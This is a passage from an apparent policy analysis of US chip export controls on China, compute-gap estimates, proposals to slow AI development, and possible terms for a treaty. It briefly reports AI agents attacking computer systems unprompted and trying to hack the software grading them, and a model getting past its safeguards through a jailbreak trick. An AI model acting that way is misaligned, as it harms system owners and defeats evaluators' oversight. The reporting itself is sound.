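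The other reason is diplomatic. Anthropic thinks that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States holds "a large capabilities advantage", and that this advantage would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. But it does not explain how the leverage would work. The engagement it describes is mostly dialogue with Chinese AI experts about shared risks, and the paper does not propose a limit on American computing power. It recommends closing the loopholes in the controls, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI, none of which depends on how China responds.

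The claim that Chinese developers take fewer precautions is better supported. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These findings are a reason to worry about China taking the lead, but they are not evidence that Chinese laboratories would become more careful if they fell further behind. Companies trying to catch up might take even fewer precautions.

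In Anthropic's preferred future the American lead is still growing in 2028, so there is no obvious moment to stop and negotiate. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, had given the Senate similar advice in written testimony, recommending policies to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra, 2025). Sullivan had used almost exactly the same words to introduce the controls in 2022. This is a consistent plan for staying ahead, but as a way to reach an agreement it has the weakness that Coral Bell found in Western rearmament.

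### Whether chips are a chokepoint

McGuire's and Anthropic's arguments both depend on chip controls producing the lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether they can. Despite its title, the article is mainly about technology denial and says little about negotiating. It argues that smugglers will keep finding routes through third countries while demand is so high, and that developers can get more out of the chips they have. DeepSeek released a strong model much more cheaply than its American competitors did, despite having less computing power. The article adds that a country can also benefit by spreading smaller models quickly through its economy, which takes fewer advanced chips.

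Anthropic replies that more efficient methods do not replace computing power, because researchers need it for the experiments that produce those methods. It also says that, according to American officials and press reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. If so, DeepSeek's success reflects poor enforcement at least as much as clever engineering. McGuire likewise calls the loopholes "a policy choice", though a government cannot end smuggling simply by deciding to.

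Anthropic's own complaints give Chatham House's argument some support. In May the company said that the gap in computing power appeared to be widening. By July it was urging tighter controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap in models through distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Both statements can be true, but together they mean that a country can fall behind in chips while catching up in models. Chip controls would then need to be combined with tighter control over who can use American models. Chatham House similarly wants the United States and its partners to add other layers of restriction, including checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud.

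### Anthropic's stake in the outcome

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain commercially if they had fewer chips. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times report republished by People's Daily Online, makes this commercial motive its main accusation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, that open-source Chinese models challenge Anthropic on cost and performance.

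Americans have raised the issue too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. It went public on 19 November, the day the new rule on remote access took effect.

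This doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong, and Anthropic would make a sacrifice by slowing down with everyone else. But it benefits from tighter controls even if China never signs an agreement, so it has a commercial reason to want the controls and much less reason to care whether they lead to limits. Nvidia has the opposite interest. An opinion article in The Washington Times complained that AI companies afraid of Chinese competition were "furiously lobbying" against chip sales, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had lobbied just as hard for them.

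### Amodei's time to slow down

In September, Amodei gave a different reason for widening the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced AI capabilities without stopping development. He wrote that AI was now helping to build its successors and that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that a group of AI agents from OpenAI had attacked computer systems that summer without being asked to, and had tried to hack the software grading them. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

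His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

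The argument includes chip controls because its middle step has a limit. As Bauschard summarises the essay, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If Chinese companies kept up their own pace, an eight-month lead would allow American companies a total delay of about eight months, and a 24-month lead would allow about 24. Amodei therefore asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Global Times report reprinted by Sputnik International, quotes his view that these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

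This argument can succeed even if Chinese leaders are not frightened. Its weakness as a route to an agreement is that the United States would be using up its lead. If it had a 24-month lead and used 16 months of it for safety work, it would be back to eight months, the gap at which McGuire thinks China will not negotiate seriously. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and their colleagues want a longer lead for both purposes, to "buy more time to manage risks" and to increase American leverage in negotiations. A government could divide the lead between the two, but it could not use the same months for both. Fist and Khan are also less certain than Amodei that pacing is worthwhile. They would prepare for it now, partly by funding better ways to check how other countries use their chips.

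Other writers question whether pacing needs an agreement with China. The essay *America First* argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, and raises the possibility that the United States could slow down by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the reverse order may be better. In the group's view, slower American progress would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. The group would then try to expand the domestic rules into an international agreement.

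Both arguments rest on Anthropic's own claim that Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American technology. The more they rely on it, the less the United States risks by slowing down alone, and the less it needs a Chinese promise. Amodei would presumably reply that China's dependence is only partial. If the United States slowed by more than its lead, it would be trusting that Chinese companies could not make the remaining progress on their own.

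During Xi's state visit in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) then returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he welcomed the channel and described his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The essay also proposes American legislation to limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. So he would offer China talks, and perhaps matching restraint by American companies, but not chips.

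### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government responded to the September essay within two days. Its commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry also objected to Amodei's call to hold back Chinese AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to curb China's development, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

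The description also appears outside Chinese propaganda. In June the technology site The Decoder had used the same phrase about an earlier essay of Amodei's, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It observed that he presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

Stan notes that the commerce ministry treated a personal blog post by Amodei, a chief executive, as if it were White House policy. It was not, though there was some overlap between the two. Amodei had cited Treasury Secretary Bessent to support his view that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Two months later the administration restricted Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres, as Tang (2026) reported in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*. Amodei had asked for a crackdown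 on remote access, but so had others, and no published evidence shows that his essay caused the rule.

Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst interviewed by the Global Times, called Amodei's argument "biased and contradictory", because Amodei accepts that worldwide pacing will need China's cooperation, yet proposes to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models, and openly seeks a wider American lead. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said the proposals put safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests into the same framework. If he is right, a Chinese official who receives an American safety proposal cannot easily tell which of these it is meant to serve.

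Pressure and cooperation can be combined, as they were in NATO's dual-track decision of 1979, but NATO was offering to limit the weapons that Moscow feared. Amodei would keep the chip controls whatever China agreed to, so Beijing would be cooperating with a country still trying to hold it back. Xiang has identified why China might refuse these terms, but he has not found a flaw in Amodei's logic.

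Anthropic answers some of this in its May paper. It says it objects to the Communist Party's use of AI for repression and military power and does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. It also suspects that Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile to influence American policy, since executives at Chinese AI companies say the controls hurt. This is plausible, but it does not answer Xiang, who did not say the controls are futile.

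The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* agrees with Amodei about the danger but argues that his solution is too narrow, because if the risks are as large as he believes, a group of democracies cannot manage them alone. It proposes a United Nations process, starting before the next big jump in capability, to work out how to verify limits. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central part in setting standards. Amodei could reply that his plan does include global coordination, which is simply the hardest step. Even so, under his plan the democracies might agree most of the rules among themselves before asking China to accept them.

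### Goldstein and Salib's trade

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose something closer to an ordinary bargain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing" and published by Lawfare on 6 October 2026, they argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to hold back China's AI development, which they call throttling, to bring about a mutual deal.

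Goldstein, Salib and McGuire all think that China will reject a limit that stops it from catching up. McGuire's solution is to make catching up look hopeless, so that China settles for less. In the simple bargaining model, this aims to lower the value of China's no-deal outcome until a frozen gap looks attractive. Goldstein and Salib would also use pressure to lower that value, but they conclude that the deal must not make second place permanent, so they would offer China better terms than a frozen gap.

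China's record on nuclear treaties gives them some support, although it signed a test ban in 1996, when it had far fewer warheads than the United States. Second place in AI may also matter less to Beijing than American writers assume. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that whoever first builds something like human-level AI will win a decisive strategic advantage. If Chinese leaders do not share that belief, they have less reason to refuse second place, but also less reason to make large concessions to avoid tighter chip controls.

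The threat could take two forms. Washington could keep its present controls and promise not to add new ones if China agreed to pacing. That would be easier for American politicians to accept, and it is close to what the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks China wants most. Or Washington could offer to lift some of its present controls. China would gain more from this, but the American lead would shrink, which is why McGuire rejects it.

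Either way, Beijing would have to believe both the threat and the promise to withdraw it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls on chips and computing power. Goldstein and Salib's trade would need some of each, because China would not fear the threat if enforcement were weak, and would gain nothing by agreeing if Washington would never relax the controls. Washington's reversals over the H20 may make the promise harder to believe than the threat.

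### Who would give the controls up

The proposals differ most in what China would receive.

| Proposal | How pressure is supposed to help | What China gets | Chip controls after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | China fears American AI and wants to limit it | Modest limits on American AI | Kept, by implication |
| Anthropic | A large lead gives Washington influence | Dialogue on safety | Kept, since the paper proposes only tighter ones |
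| Amodei | The lead gives American companies time to slow down | Coordination on safety | Kept |
| Goldstein and Salib | China agrees to pacing to avoid throttling | A mutual deal, without permanent second place | At least partly negotiable |

Only Goldstein and Salib treat American restrictions as something to trade. The others want to use the controls to lead China to agree to something else, the way Acheson wanted to use Western rearmament.

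One respectable reason for refusing to trade the controls is that, if American chips would strengthen the Chinese army, they would still do so after Beijing signed an agreement on AI safety. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, The Steady State and Jenkins (2026) say that export controls exist to protect America's strategic advantages, even at a commercial cost, and accuse the Trump administration of abandoning them for business interests. Bonnie Jenkins was in charge of arms control at the State Department under Biden, but that experience need not make her favour a trade, since arms control negotiators usually know which weapons their own side can give up and which it needs.

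However, keeping the controls makes China's decision harder. Under McGuire's plan, China would accept limits on its AI and still be unable to buy the chips to reach them. If the limit were an equal ceiling on both countries' computing power, it might not restrict China for some years, because the controls would already be keeping China below it. The agreement would then bind mainly the United States, which Beijing might like but which would be an odd result for a policy of negotiating from strength.

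### Selling chips instead of withholding them

Huang and Commerce Secretary Lutnick would use the Chinese shortage differently. They want Chinese developers to keep using American technology, arguing that the US gains more leverage from their dependence than from denying them chips. If a Chinese company builds its software around Nvidia's chips, switching to Huawei's is slow and expensive, and Huawei loses the orders it needs to improve. Washington can also threaten to cut off a company that is still buying, but it has much less to threaten the company with once it has stopped the sales.

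This is a serious objection to maximum pressure. McGuire would close every route at once. He could still offer to reopen one, but he has ruled that out. A government that kept allowing some sales could make them conditional on an agreement and stop them if China broke it. Goldstein and Salib's threat of throttling would likewise be stronger against a country that had more to lose.

But dependence also requires a willing buyer, and Beijing has repeatedly told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes. After Trump approved the H200, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States had received little in return for chips that China did not want. Lutnick may have made Beijing more reluctant by announcing the strategy in public.

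American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* replies that for 25 years the United States surrendered one industry after another to China in pursuit of the promised benefits of trade. It calls for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies. The history is a fair warning, but many of those industries moved because production in China was cheaper, which is not why Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. A more direct difficulty comes from an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, cited in Anthropic's paper, who said that American chips would make a "huge" difference but dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own. If he is right, China could buy American chips while developing its own, and American leverage would last only until Chinese factories caught up.

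The dependence argument works better for rented chips than for imported ones. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their best models on American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Both companies chose to rely on a supply that Washington could interrupt, and Beijing, which stopped purchases of the H20, does not seem to have stopped them. In principle, the United States could therefore threaten to cut off that supply without making any new sales. The November 2026 rule began to restrict it, and the administration did not publicly ask for anything in exchange.

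## How large the chip leverage is and how long it may last

A threat to cut off rented chips works only if losing them would seriously hurt Chinese companies. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published estimates of how far behind in compute those companies would be by 2030 if Washington enforced its controls strictly, and how far behind if it made deals instead. The difference between the two scenarios roughly measures what the United States can offer or withhold.

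### Strict enforcement or deals

Rhodium compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its strict scenario, where Washington enforces the rules on remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio of US to Chinese compute doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. After that, the ratio depends mostly on how fast China can expand its own chip production.

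In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. The gap peaks at a factor of 7 in 2027 and then shrinks. Even this scenario assumes that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rentals.

| Compute gap | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
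| Transactional policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |

If Chinese chip production is weak, relief from US chip controls would narrow the 2030 gap from 17 times to 5. Strong Chinese production would narrow it by the same amount without any relief.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Strict enforcement would also be difficult. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They found signs of these chips in trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server. China reports 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping to China. Some are ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000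 each on average, which is what AI servers cost.

Nvidia has since reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. But Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

A sixfold gap means Chinese firms have about 17 per cent as much compute as the United States. Two widely quoted estimates are much lower, at 4 per cent and 2 per cent.

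The 4 per cent figure comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which he wrote after Trump approved the H200 in December 2025. He multiplied the performance of each chip by the number that Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make in 2026. For Huawei he assumed 2 million chips, a deliberately generous number. With a more likely 1 million, Huawei's total computing power came to less than 3 per cent of Nvidia's. He expected the two percentages to fall to 2 and 1 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. When Anthropic repeated the 4 and 2 per cent figures in May, it did not mention that they came from the generous case.

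The research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar result with newer data. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with as much computing power on paper as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would then produce just under 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch's range of uncertainty.

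In his essay on AI talks, McGuire wrote that China would produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. He does not show the calculation, but his comparison includes Google and Amazon, which also design their own AI chips, and this makes China's share smaller.

All these estimates compare one year's production, whereas Rhodium compares everything installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, including chips they bought before the bans, smuggled chips and rented ones. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, when Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chip. If each smuggled chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips would be about 1.1 million H100s, which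 is more than Huawei's output for 2026.

A chip's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but an American data centre can have Chinese customers.

The production figures are the better guide to what a licence is worth, because they show how little China can make for itself. An H200 does as many operations a second as an H100. If the ten or so approved companies bought their full allowance of 75,000 H200s each, they would get almost as much computing power as Huawei will produce all year. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make in a single year until 2028 or 2029. Although the chips are old, the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories could use this generation to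 build training supercomputers as capable as American ones at about 50 per cent higher cost.

### Memory and lithography

Huawei's most urgent problem is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make this year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which suits the chips to processing a user's request but makes them worse at generating the answer. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

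If Huawei relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Analysts expect CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the number of silicon wafers it uses for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei, down from 73 times. But Nvidia's chips will also get much more computing power out of each gigabyte, so its total output would still be about 100 times Huawei's, compared with almost 200 times in 2026. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could buy at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

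The other problem is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, and Epoch does not expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, can therefore fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can. SMIC is also slower. Turning a wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip takes about eight months, compared with about three for similar work at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

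Other Chinese companies make AI chips too. One of them, Cambricon, has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Some of Cambricon's growth may therefore come at Huawei's expense.

Huawei hopes to get around the lithography problem by stacking layers of circuits. It plans to first use this method in an AI chip in 2030. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers together, because US controls don't cover them. Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028.

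In an optimistic case, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its output in 2026, but still only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Rhodium's strong-production case, in which Chinese firms have a fifth as much compute as the United States in 2030 despite strict enforcement, therefore looks hard to achieve, though still possible because Huawei won't be the only Chinese supplier.

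### Whether the controls speed up substitution

American Affairs (2026) argues that the controls forced Chinese chip companies to work with the government and advance "on a compressed timetable". It says that making chipmaking equipment at home is now Beijing's top industrial priority. Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Nvidia once had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips, but Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to half, and later that it had fallen to zero. The American controls do not explain all of this decline, because Beijing also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips.

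More customers can make Huawei's products better, because Chinese developers who are short of compute have good reason to find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. Epoch thinks this could eventually help Huawei a great deal, but it has barely started. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei chips, and it went back to Nvidia.

Production figures give less support to the idea that controls backfire. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch, found that the best Western chip was about three times as powerful as the best Chinese one, down from roughly ten times in 2018. A year later Epoch estimated Nvidia's advantage at almost seven times and expected it to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Some of that change comes from the two reports' use of different measures. But by McGuire's measure, Huawei's newest chips are less powerful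 than the one they replace, perhaps because SMIC struggles to make the older design.

Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls. Anthropic points out that China had launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund years earlier. The Institute for Progress thinks selling H200s would do little to slow China's effort to make its own chips, which suggests withholding them does little to speed it up. The controls have probably made China try harder to build its own chips while limiting how many it can produce. Chinese buyers who can't get US chips turn to Huawei, but restrictions on equipment and memory keep Huawei from meeting their demand.

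### When waiting starts to cost leverage

Growing demand for computing power makes relief from the controls worth more to China. McGuire estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018. The think tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip supply cannot keep up with demand and that this gives the United States more leverage. The shortage also means that the United States gives up more by granting a licence, since each chip sold to China is one that an American company can't buy.

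Chinese companies may not have the money to take full advantage of relief from chip controls. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Brookings considers lack of capital a constraint separate from the chip shortage, but McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't buy the chips. If Brookings is right, relief is worth less to China than the chip shortage suggests.

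Export licences lose value as China makes more of its own chips, and a licence for a particular chip also loses value as better chips appear. Huawei plans to release a chip more powerful than the H200 at the end of 2027. It may not be able to make many, so Chinese firms might still want H200s, but the offer would appeal to them less.

The table below compares the two forces using Rhodium's estimates and three assumptions: relief means switching from strict enforcement to the transactional policy, total compute installed in the United States is the same under both, and China cares about the percentage increase in its compute.

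| Year and Chinese production | China's compute under strict enforcement, as a share of the US total | With relief | Increase due to relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 14% | 71% |
| 2030, weak | 6% | 20% | 240% |
| 2030, strong | 20% | 33% | 67% |

If Chinese production is weak, the United States gains leverage by waiting, because relief would increase China's compute by less than three-quarters in 2027 but more than triple it in 2030. The 2030 figure overstates the effect of relief first offered that year. Rhodium assumes that the transactional policy has already been in place for several years, and Chinese firms would need time to find and pay for the extra compute.

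If production is strong, the percentage gain hardly changes, but the United States gives up much more of its lead. Relief in 2027 would leave it with 7 times as much compute as China, while relief in 2030 would leave it with only 3 times as much. China would also need the deal less in 2030, because even without relief it would be closer to the United States than relief would have brought it in 2027.

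If we also assume that China's share rises in a straight line from 8 per cent in 2027 to 20 per cent in 2030, it passes 14 per cent in about the middle of 2028. Beijing could refuse relief in 2027 and by then be as close to the United States as relief would have brought it. In this case, the United States starts to lose leverage from 2027. But Epoch expects the memory shortage to hold Huawei back until about 2028, so production would more likely start slowly and then speed up, and China might not reach 14 per cent until late 2028 or 2029.

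Washington can therefore probably wait until 2028 without losing much leverage, but waiting until 2030 is a bet that Chinese memory production will disappoint. CXMT's output over the next two years should show both governments how good that bet is. Beijing's expectations matter as much as the actual output, because a government that overestimates its factories would undervalue relief from the controls, however severe the shortage. McGuire thinks China refused Nvidia's H20 chips as a negotiating tactic. He considers it much less likely that the government does not fully understand how little its factories can make.

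### How a compute gap affects capabilities

McGuire expects China to negotiate when it is frightened by what American AI can do. So far a large gap in compute has produced only a modest gap in capabilities. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 Rhodium report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, rated the United States and its allies dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. A Stanford study that spring concluded that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. In May, McGuire estimated the US lead at eight months.

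If the computing power behind leading models grows 4.2-fold a year, then by a rough calculation a country with a sixth as much compute should reach any given level about 15 months later. China's actual lag is eight months or less, so its developers must be making up about half of that 15-month lag or more in other ways, such as distillation and more efficient methods.

The gap between the leading American and Chinese projects also depends on how each country divides its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. No American company can use the whole American lead, and China could narrow the gap by giving more of its chips to one Chinese project.

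By the same calculation, doubling the compute gap from 6-fold to 12-fold adds only about six months. Strict chip controls alone would increase an eight-month lead to about 14 months, less than the 18 or 24 that McGuire hopes for. If China also lost distillation and its other ways of making up the difference, a 12-fold gap would leave it about 21 months behind. His prediction therefore depends on cutting off China's access to American models as well as chips.

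In November 2026 the American government and AI companies began to act against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, describes how they moved against all three within a month, and puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months. It is too soon to know what effect the restrictions will have, because laboratories need time to train the models that will show it.

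Beijing may be more alarmed by what American models can do than by how far ahead they are. Mythos alarmed Chinese officials in the spring because of what it could do to computer networks, even though American companies were only a few months ahead. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Companies also need compute to run models after training them. With 12 times as much compute as China, the United States could run far more AI agents to search for software flaws or design weapons, even if China's best model were just as good.

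The effect could be much larger if AI systems learn to build their successors without human help, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement. Rhodium considers it an open question whether this would give the leading country a decisive advantage or bring gradual change. If the advantage is decisive, a compute lead could quickly become a large lead in capabilities, because the systems would need chips to run their experiments. China might then be desperate for a deal well before 2030, just when the United States had the most to lose by slowing down. If the change is gradual, Chinese companies could stay several months behind, as they have until now, and Beijing would have much less reason to accept American terms.

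## What a trade of chips for compute limits would require

Even if Beijing became willing to bargain, negotiators would have to settle what each side hands over and in what order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the fullest drafts of the limit itself. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The paper proposes a worldwide halt that might last decades, which goes well beyond a trade. But it also spells out what a cap, a register and an inspection would involve, and it includes rules for selling chips to China.

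### What Washington could give

The United States could offer finished chips, remote access to chips, chipmaking equipment or a promise to add no new controls. These offers differ mainly in how easily it could take them back.

| Concession | What China would gain | How Washington could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Compute that it owns, for a few years | Stop further deliveries, but not recover the chips |
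| Remote access | Compute in data centres abroad | Cut it off almost at once |
| Chipmaking equipment | The means to make chips for many years | Withhold parts and repairs, but not recover the machines |
| No new controls | A more predictable supply | Break the promise at any time |

The current H200 licences show how Washington could ration finished chips. Nvidia may ship China at most half as many H200s as it sells to American customers, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). But Beijing would concede little for chips that Huawei can nearly match; the Carnegie Endowment reports that it wants foreign chips only to fill gaps in domestic supply.

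Offering chipmaking equipment would probably win more from China than offering chips, because it would help China make its own, but it is also the hardest concession to reverse. For this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues would normally let members sell one another AI chips, which wear out or become outdated within a few years, but would require both the United States and China to consent to sales of chipmaking machines. Otherwise, a country could join, build up its factories and then leave. Washington would keep some hold over machines already sold. Esposito and Sergi note that the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still repair and upgrade machines inside Chinese factories, so their governments could order them to stop.

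A promise of no new controls would give China no more compute than the existing rules allow. It would still be a concession, because Washington could no longer respond when Nvidia designed another chip just inside the limits. Negotiators would have to say whether closing a loophole counts as a new control.

### What Beijing could give

China could offer to cap its training runs, register its chips and admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model that used more than 10^23. A run above 10^22 could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, had approved it in writing. These limits are low, given that DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model and that developers worldwide had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed 10^24 ceiling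 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high, because nobody can predict how much training will make a model dangerous.

The register would cover every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to list its clusters, with locations and serial numbers. It would then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. According to the paper's calculations, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so owners of clusters too small to register could not easily break the ban.

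An accurate register would be awkward for China, because some of its best chips are smuggled. Listing them would expose the owners and their suppliers to American penalties, so Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty. Registration would also be hard to undo, because even if Beijing later expelled inspectors, American officials would still know where its data centres were. Those locations would be sensitive, since the draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the data centres of a country that was trying to build superintelligence.

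### Paying for a compute limit with compute

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to give up missiles, whereas a chip trade would give China more compute in return for a limit on compute. Under the earlier training-run assumptions, one Chinese company using its full allowance of H200s could reach the 10^24 ceiling in about nine hours.

How much this matters depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader has 12 units of compute and the rival has 1, the gap Rhodium Group forecasts for 2027 if Washington enforces its controls strictly.

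An equal ceiling of 10 units would force the leader to cut from 12 units to 10 and let the rival grow from 1 to 10. The rival would not have to stay in second place, and it could use as much chip relief as Washington was likely to offer. But if it grew to the ceiling, the two countries' combined compute would rise from 13 units to 20. The leader could avoid that increase at first by selling the rival its 2 excess units instead of retiring them. The total would then stay at 13, split 10 and 3, but the leader's advantage would fall from 12 times to just over 3.

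A freeze at present levels would bind both countries at once and keep the rival in second place. It would also leave the United States almost no compute to offer, because the rival could replace its worn-out chips with American ones but could add more only if the United States gave up part of its own share. Washington would have to offer something else in return for a freeze, such as restraint by its own companies or concessions on trade.

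A cap on single training runs would limit what each country did with its chips but not how many it had. Suppose the cap is set at the largest run the rival can complete in 60 days with its 1 unit. The leader could finish the same run in five days, but it could no longer use all 12 units to train a much bigger model. It could use its remaining capacity for experiments, or to run 12 times as many AI agents as the rival. The cap would mainly constrain the leader at first, but the leader would keep most of the practical benefits of having more chips.

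| Limit | Whom it binds at first | Does the rival stay second? | Room for chip relief |
|---|---|---|---|
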